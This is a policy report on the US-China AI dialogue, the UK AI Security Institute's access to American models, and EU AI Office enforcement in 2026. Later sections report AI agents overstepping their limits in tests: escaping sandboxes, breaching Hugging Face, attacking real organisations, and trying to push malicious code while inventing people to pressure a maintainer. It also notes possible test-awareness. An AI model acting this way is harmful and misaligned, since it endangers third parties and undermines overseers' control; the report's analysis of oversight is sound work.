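Bessent is the most prominent figure on the American side. He led the American team in New York on 20 September, with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting as economic and trade consultations and covers AI in one sentence at the end. It is unclear whether Bessent and He Lifeng chair the SI Dialogue itself, since neither government's AI clause names a chair. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, to the first meeting.

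Putting trade officials in charge helps because they meet often and have direct access to their leaders, but it also makes it easier to repeat what went wrong in Geneva. Sheehan and the Brookings paper both argue for keeping AI safety separate from export controls, and Sheehan says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in exchange for chips. Washington left chips out of its September proposal, but keeping them out will be harder if the same few people continue to negotiate tariffs, chips and AI in the same week.

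The September clauses also leave open whether CAISI or any Chinese testing body takes part. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. CAISI would be a natural choice for a discussion of testing, although its work now includes looking for weaknesses in Chinese models. The Treasury could also draw on the National Security Agency and CISA, its partners in the classified testing process, but they could tell institutes abroad less than CAISI could about what they learned from the Chinese. China has no single agency to send, because its counterpart to the institutes is a coalition of universities and research bodies.

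### Shenzhen and the November round

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue so far in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The summit in Shenzhen the following week was supposed to advance the dialogue.

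Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At least as Bessent described it, the agreement goes well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but how far is uncertain because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of a "major military operation". The narrower version would let armed forces use AI to choose targets every day, provided a person had ordered the operation.

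The Chinese account is vaguer and doesn't mention military decisions. According to the state news agency Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI and wanted it to remain under human control. Trump mentioned super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a further agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The article is weak evidence of what the two leaders settled, because BigGo is a news aggregator and neither Bessent's reported remarks nor Xinhua's account includes such an agreement.

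Whether the leaders' meeting on 19 November counts as the round promised for that month depends on what the governments meant by an "exchange". The Korea Times took the word to mean the leaders' own meeting, in which case the round produced, at most, the understanding on military decisions. The Associated Press had described it as a dialogue specifically on AI, which sounds more like a session for officials. The Xinhua and AsiaOne reports on Shenzhen give no date, attendance or results for such a session, and they don't mention the incident channel. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. There is no good evidence that it was working by the end of the month.

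The summit did little to reduce the rivalry over the technology. Three days before it, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal will test the détente. Middle-power institutes have seen no sign yet that better relations will make Washington more relaxed about foreign testers.

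### What the talks should contain

Proposals for the dialogue differ in how much they would ask of anyone outside it.

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" proposes very modest talks, partly to help each side make its own systems safer. Sheehan especially wants the two governments to compare how they test for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering novel pathogens or evading a human operator's control. Comparing tests is delicate because a good test for an ability can come close to a guide for building it. Sheehan would therefore favour sharing techniques that add far more to safety than to capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Where the details were too sensitive, officials could discuss only general approaches.

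China has four years' experience of detailed AI regulation, including compulsory registration and testing of models. Sheehan thinks the United States, too, could learn from these regulatory methods without copying the censorship.

The other purpose is to find out what the rival is doing. If neither government knows how the other tests its models, each will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win. Sheehan doesn't expect American officials to believe a Chinese assurance that somebody is testing for a risk. But experts who discuss the subject at length can often tell whether their counterparts have thought about it seriously.

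A well-prepared delegation could still describe tests that its country's companies rarely run, and Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk does not guarantee action. Third-country testers could help without joining the talks. An institute in London or Singapore can download many Chinese models and check whether the safeguards that Chinese officials describe work. CAISI can do the same, but Beijing would find an American result easier to dismiss. The most advanced American models are harder to check because they are closed. Published test methods could also ease the problem Sheehan raises about sensitive techniques, because discussing a procedure that Singapore has already made public would reveal no secrets to either side.

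MacCarthy and Schonander also want parallel action, but they put more weight on a permanent working relationship. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to compare tests, safeguards and ways to keep a model in a secure environment, and could contact each other between meetings about urgent problems. The talks could cover the security of open-source models, since anyone who downloads one can remove the developer's protections. But MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States should not use the talks to press China to give up open release.

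MacCarthy and Schonander contrast this with two more ambitious ideas. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the talks could define red lines on matters such as cyber operations, model theft and military escalation. Either would create much more demand for an outside tester. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas go too far for now, and the September texts support their view.

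MacCarthy and Schonander's plan doesn't require outside testers at first, but it could admit them later if the talks grow into a wider group of specialised officials. They see the international network of safety institutes as an instructive model, and regret that it left China out. They insist that the wider forum should have no regulatory role. Britain and Singapore could easily accept that condition, but the EU's AI Office would fit badly because it enforces a law. Joining late would put all the newcomers at a disadvantage, because Washington and Beijing would already have chosen which risks to cover and probably which tests to use.

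Chinese officials describe the dialogue's purpose more broadly. In May, Guo Jiakun presented cooperation between the two "leading AI powers" as a way to improve AI governance for the benefit of the international community. In September, Xi spoke of guarding together against misuse and malicious use. Other countries could have a role in this, though more obviously as supporters of a political project than as testers. Beijing is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization for them to join. Washington has rejected the broader aim. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

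These versions therefore have only one element in common, an exchange between two governments about risks and testing, which the two could hold by themselves.

### Effects on the institutes so far

No safety institute is known to have gained or lost access to a model because of the dialogue. The White House asked American companies in September to hold new models back from AISI, but the reason was its own agencies' reviews. The September clauses don't deal with access. In May, Bessent talked of keeping models from non-state actors. That remains the main reason to expect an institute to lose access, and it would be a much stronger reason if the idea returned in a later agreement.

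There is no sign that the dialogue has affected the institutes' resources either. Neither power has offered to share test results with third countries, so a finance minister in London or Tokyo cannot rely on them instead of funding a national institute. The most likely harm is delay, which could occur if CAISI joined the exchange on testing and had less time for its partners in the network.

The dialogue could strengthen the institutes' authority because it excludes their governments. A Japanese or Canadian minister gets no warnings from a channel that runs only between Washington and Beijing, so they still need somebody at home who can detect a dangerous model and explain it. That need may be greater if the two powers know things that they don't pass on. No government has yet given this as a reason for backing its institute, but it is a plausible response to exclusion. The evidence would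 be ministers citing the channel when they ask for money or new powers for their institutes.

The biggest near-term risk to the institutes is a loss of influence. They have spent three years working out how to test a model before release, and two governments that together oversee most frontier developers now plan to exchange information on the same subject. If the US and China settled on common tests, developers would have good reason to run those first. Other governments may also copy the arrangements. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). But exchanging information is far from agreeing on a test, and the Geneva talks suggest that the two governments may never get that far.

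The institutes have some time to propose their own methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AISI is due to publish details of its proposed international standards before then. American and Chinese officials could use those standards as a starting point for their exchange on testing. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so AISI would probably do best to offer the standards as technical advice that either country can use at home.

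## The UK institute's access to American models

The US government interfered with AISI's access to American models twice in 2026, through the June export controls and the September request to developers. The September request became public on the day Trump and Xi met in Washington, so it is the most obvious case to examine for displacement.

### Agreements between the two countries

In April 2024, the British and American safety institutes signed a memorandum agreeing to test advanced models together and to share research, access to models and expert staff. Later that year, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development. The testers also examined Claude's safeguards and found ways around them.

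The memorandum set out how the UK and US institutes would work together. Companies still chose whether to give the institutes access to their models, and other parts of the US government could still object.

In September 2025 the two governments signed a broader memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. They promised a closer partnership between AISI and CAISI, but the United States suspended the deal that December because of wider disagreements about trade. The institutes kept working together, and in July 2026 they published a joint preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Specialists can evidently keep cooperating while their governments quarrel, at least when both sides want the result. CAISI had its own reasons to study a Chinese model, so this cooperation is weak evidence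 of how readily Washington would share an American one.

### Mythos and the June export controls

AISI first tested a Mythos model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and it tested a newer version of that model in May. Anthropic didn't introduce Mythos 5 until June, although IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* uses that name for the April model. Poireault (2026) reports in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* that Mythos 5, which has restricted access, came out together with Fable 5, a version with guardrails that is available to everyone.

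Both models were days old when the Commerce Department put them under export controls on 12 June. Anthropic would need a licence to send them abroad or to give foreigners access to them inside the United States. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards. The government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model had to stay restricted until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

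According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the alarm. The supposed jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and identify its flaws. Anthropic replied that rival models could do this too and that people defending computer systems did it routinely. Export specialists doubted that the Commerce Department had the legal power to act, since customers use these models remotely and nobody ships them abroad.

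Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, had officials lobby the White House over the weekend for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. Britain wanted the exemption to cover the whole country, including hospitals and financial firms that had built Fable 5 into their work, and granting it would almost certainly have led every other ally to ask for the same. Insiders thought Trump was more likely to lift the controls for everyone than to exempt one country.

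That is what happened on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then added a filter that blocked the disputed technique in over 99% of cases. IT Pro reported that the company had also offered the US government expanded early access. Britain therefore regained the models through a settlement between Anthropic and Washington, which also gave American officials earlier access to future models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* points out that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

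### How Washington came to test first

The US government had already arranged early access to models. Its institute, now called CAISI, signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and still had a partnership with Anthropic for pre-release testing when the June controls began. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to US government reviews.

Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, added the government process that includes classified measurement of models' cyber abilities. Companies take part voluntarily. According to Axios, David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, made sure the order avoided a licensing system, which he thinks would help the biggest developers capture their regulator. Negotiations cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Kerry (2026) in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*.

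American agencies can test a model before its release without excluding other institutes. In 2024, the UK and US institutes tested the same models together. But if another institute has to wait for the American review to finish, it has less time to test the model before release. If a developer hands over a model 30 days before release and American agencies use all 30, the other institute gets it on the same day as the public.

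A company may find it hard to say no even when an arrangement is "voluntary". In June, Anthropic turned down a request to pause two models and then lost the use of both for 18 days. It would have had good reason to comply with the next request, whatever the order allowed.

### The September request and the October reversal

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos in cyber defence. It did not let AISI test the model first, although it gave access to similar American organisations. IT Pro, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. OpenAI did have AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September.

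British officials worried about American companies turning protectionist. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September (Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

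A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to be sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Such a policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks before, unless American reviewers had already finished reviewing the model.

It is less clear whether the same policy explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was coordinating with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad. The government was therefore probably involved by 1 September. But Anthropic declined to comment on the request, and the White House did not reply to questions.

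The Telegraph reported a change of course on 11 October. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its early access and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. Narayan had reportedly lobbied for this (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He also credited the King's recent AI summit with bringing ministers and technology executives together.

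Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a 17-day interruption, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. At least 40 days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reversal, and the reports do not say whether AISI has since received that model.

It is also unclear whether AISI tested the models that American companies released in November. By 25 November its blog had no results for any of them, and its latest posts were a month old. AISI keeps many results private and may publish others later, so the absence of results is weak evidence of a new restriction. But the October promise still lacks public confirmation.

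| Model | Date in 2026 | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April | Tested in April; newer version tested in May |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Announced in June | Under export controls 12–30 June; tested in July |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Launched 1 September | Withheld before launch; later access unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released 3 September | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Launched 22 September | Reportedly covered by the White House request |
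| Models released in November | November | No published results by 25 November |

### Whether the talks with China played a part

The main evidence for blaming the US-China talks is timing. Politico's story appeared on the day of the summit, and Bessent had talked in May about keeping advanced models away from non-state actors. A government preparing to discuss dangerous models with a rival might well want to know where its own models were.

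The order of events does not fit this account well. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the summit, and before Bessent proposed the incident channel. The official explanation in September also closely matched the one in June, that American systems had to be made secure before foreigners could use the models. Some of the same people were involved both times, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who took part in the June negotiations with Anthropic and whose office made the September request.

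June is an imperfect comparison because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue. But the jailbreak claim is known to have triggered the June controls, and no official is reported to have linked them to Beijing.

The reversal is stronger evidence that no understanding with China required Washington to keep models from AISI. If one had, restoring access in October would have meant breaking or renegotiating it. The White House gave way to Britain within weeks, while the agreement with China did not change and the plan for another US-China exchange in November stood.

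Officials may not have given their real reasons. Some in London suspected protectionism. Another possible reason is concern about AISI's own security. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people on the internet. An American official or an Anthropic manager could have taken that as a reason for caution, though no one is reported to have said so. The timing fits this explanation at least as well as it fits one based on the summit.

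The episode should therefore count as a unilateral American act, not as crowding out by the SI Dialogue. The dialogue could still matter indirectly, because Washington values AISI partly for joint work such as the test of Kimi K3. If Chinese officials began to share credible test results of their own, Britain would have a little less to offer in return for access.

### What AISI learned from its access in 2026

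How much Britain loses when it is shut out depends on what AISI would otherwise have found, and AISI's cyber tests give the clearest measure of this. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

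OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the attack, in two of ten attempts (dig.watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering an alarm, so these results do not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended organisation.

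Results like these go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete unaided was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. At the February rate, task length grows by about a fifth in 40 days, the minimum delay for Mythos 5.1. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the February trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting acceleration or a single jump.

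Some findings depend on both early access and AISI's ability, as a trusted testing partner, to switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. AISI switched them off for the test that went wrong in July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet: nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

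In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no harm from the attempt. AISI warned against reading too much into the numbers, because it had left the internet open to the agents and a faulty instruction in some runs made the task look impossible by the intended route. But an agent also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were sound. An institute that could use only the public version, with the filters on, would have been much less likely to see this behavior.

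Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but after AISI's follow-up work they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic might have trained the newer models better, or the models might have recognised that they were being tested. The answer affects how far people should trust newer models, and an outside institute can investigate this only if it has access to those models.

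AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows why a developer's own tests are not enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks. But AISI reported on 28 September that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right, since a model may behave better on ordinary coding and worse on a hard hacking task. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, notes that the system card also describes independent tests in which Astra attempted such attacks, but criticises OpenAI for leaving those findings out of the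 launch announcement.

Open-weight models and published test results could partly substitute for access to closed American models. AISI found in July that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute limited to open models would therefore be studying systems some months behind the frontier. American non-profit testers could also publish findings about closed models. The British government could read those findings, but it could not choose the tests or ask for a private briefing before a model's release.

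The weeks without access in September probably disrupted AISI's work less than they would have at another time. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had already suspended its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident and could resume most of its evaluation work only around 1 October. Even with access to Mythos 5.1, it could not have run its most dangerous tests for most of September.

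AISI's standing at home didn't suffer. On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, the government named Jade Leung, one of AISI's leaders, as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to a new AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In its November letter to Burnham, the institute also said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. It thought, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it. Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). An institute can keep this kind of authority through a few weeks without new models, but a longer exclusion would weaken it, because the institute's warnings would depend increasingly on what companies chose to publish.

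### How far Britain can rely on its access

After the reversal, Narayan, the minister, was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems justified, even though British lobbying appears to have worked.

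In June, Britain asked for an exemption from a national security order and did not get one. In October it asked Washington to stop delaying one specialised institute, whose findings help American companies repair their products. This was a much smaller request, and Britain could cite AISI's three years of work to support it. It is unclear from the reports how much the lobbying contributed, or whether the White House simply decided that its reviews could run alongside AISI's. A minister's successful argument is useful evidence of influence, but the reports describe no written terms, so the next minister may have to make the same argument to a different official.

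The US government has some reasons of its own not to repeat the June controls. Kerry, who was acting US Commerce Secretary when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013, compares the controls to that affair because both led allies to look for alternatives to American technology. Some 46 countries are now publicly funding about 135 projects to build their own AI. Kerry wants the US government to return to safety reviews through the international network of institutes, including for the most advanced models.

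Britain has a £500 million fund for its own AI developers, several times AISI's annual budget, and The Next Web argues that the June controls strengthened the case for the fund. AISI might one day be able to test British models that no foreign government could withdraw, but those tests wouldn't reveal much about the American models that British companies use in the meantime.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI reduce its dependence by doing more work that does not need early access. For instance, it could help private British firms become trusted testers or develop ways to verify what AI agents have done. Several other institutes already use AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect. Such work would protect AISI's influence over methods, and perhaps its budget, if American companies shut it out again, but it would not replace the warnings that come from early tests.

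The other option is to legally require developers to provide the access they now give voluntarily. In November Burnham proposed that independent experts should verify how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. Parliament could legislate for something similar. But the US government was the obstacle in both June and September, and a British statute does not bind the Commerce Department. A company facing an American order to withhold a model and a British order to hand it over would have to break one of them or withdraw the model from Britain. The EU already has legal powers over these companies, but it also lost access to Anthropic's two models in June.

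## The EU AI Office and access backed by law

When Washington cut off Anthropic's two models in June 2026, EU law already entitled the EU to inspect such models, but the EU could not yet enforce it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained enforcement powers on 2 August and uses them through its AI Office. The June cutoff is therefore poor evidence of how useful those powers are. Since August, the Commission has had to deal with a model it struggled to obtain and with AI agents that broke out of their developers' test environments. Both cases are better evidence of whether a body backed by law and a large market is more secure than AISI, which depends on goodwill.

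### What the Commission can do to a company

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that the rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. All providers must document their models. Those with the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, and assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

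Officials prefer to begin with talks. In "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission describes as its first tool of choice, the AI Office and a company go through the company's safety practices. If talks are not enough, the office can turn to its legal powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out in order:

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model. The Commission can fine a company merely for refusing.
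2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** The office can do this if the information is insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. It can use its own staff or appoint experts from the panel. The company has to give them access, which can include the source code.
3. **Require changes (Article 93).** If the office finds a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model on the EU market, or withdraw or recall it. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

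The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission imposes the fines itself, without having to wait for 27 national regulators.

The procedure may be slow, however. A company that answered an information request late but adequately might start selling its model before the Commission had grounds to insist on access.

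Most of the leading developers have also signed a Code of Practice, which sets out how to comply with the Act. Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that stayed out. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information. Meta still has to obey the Act, so a company that left the Code would lose some of the Commission's trust and still be bound by the law.

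The AI Office has a small staff for the powers it holds. Before those powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has far more technical staff than that. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can bring in outside experts, but few people anywhere are qualified to test a frontier model.

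### How the EU obtained Mythos

The EU began seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before the Commission could compel companies to grant it. In May 2026, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to secure access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier then said that once the AI Office had its powers in August, the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed" (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). OpenAI had already offered the Commission access to its latest model.

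Anthropic made its offer after meeting Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May. ENISA was to be the first EU body to join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. It was also unclear how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European officials used the model (heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*).

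The American directive of 12 June arrived before they had finished. Accounts differ on what the EU lost. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, described the Commission as having "recently gained access" to Anthropic's latest models. But according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official had confirmed in early June that the agency had no active access. The Financial Times may have meant Anthropic's offer, or the Fable 5 model, which anyone could use for a few days. The EU most likely lost a promise of access to Mythos rather than a testing programme already under way.

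Two of Anthropic's other partners, the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept their access to Mythos Preview while ENISA was cut off (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Both had joined earlier, but they are also American, which probably mattered more because the order was aimed at foreigners.

After Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) said the EU would "presumably" regain access. That took another ten weeks. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may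 use the model only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. This restriction lets ENISA look for weaknesses in European software, but it may prevent the agency from testing safeguards as AISI does.

| Model | UK: AISI | EU: ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in April | Place in Glasswing offered about 1 June; no active access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Tested in July | Testing confirmed on 10 September |
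| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Withheld before launch | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release | Access about a week after release |

Wherever either body gained access, AISI was ahead of the EU, despite having no legal powers. Companies are wary of giving a regulator access, as RUSI observes, and this may explain part of the gap, although ENISA itself does not enforce the AI Act. Experience probably explains more of it, since AISI had been testing models for over two years, while European officials had to work out the security arrangements from scratch. The Commission and ENISA are now working with the EU's Joint Research Centre on a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026, which should remove one cause of delay.

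It is hard to tell whether the new law helped. ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the Commission's powers took effect in August, and Regnier had publicly mentioned those powers in May. But Anthropic made its offer two months before they applied, and OpenAI gave ENISA two models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, with much less trouble. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement. The prospect of the new powers may have made both companies more helpful. But because the access was voluntary, nobody yet knows how quickly the Commission could force a company to hand over a model.

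### The Hugging Face breach and the planned investigations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had guessed login details during a security test and entered the systems of three real companies.

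The Commission has responded fairly quickly. By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). It asked how they protect their models, whether they let independent outsiders test them and how they monitor them after release. OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the breaches. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office had found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

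On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

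The companies' best defence is that the Act does not cover what happened. It exempts "research, testing and development" of models that have not been placed on the market or put into service (MLex, 2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from a test. He said it was "a bit of a stretch" to call an escape "putting into service". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises his argument and the Commission's reply.

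An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and compared this to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The breach affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers. The official's view is a sensible aim for a law on dangerous technology, but it is not a strong reading of the exemption, which depends on whether the model has been released, not on where the damage occurs.

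The Commission has another argument that does not rely on the escape. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. On this view, a company that sells a model in the EU must also have managed the risks while testing it. Bloomberg's sources likewise described the possible case as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is the better one for models that later went on sale, because the exemption covers only models that are not on the market. But it is harder to reconcile with the official's promise to leave the testing phase alone, and it would not help much with a model that a laboratory keeps for itself.

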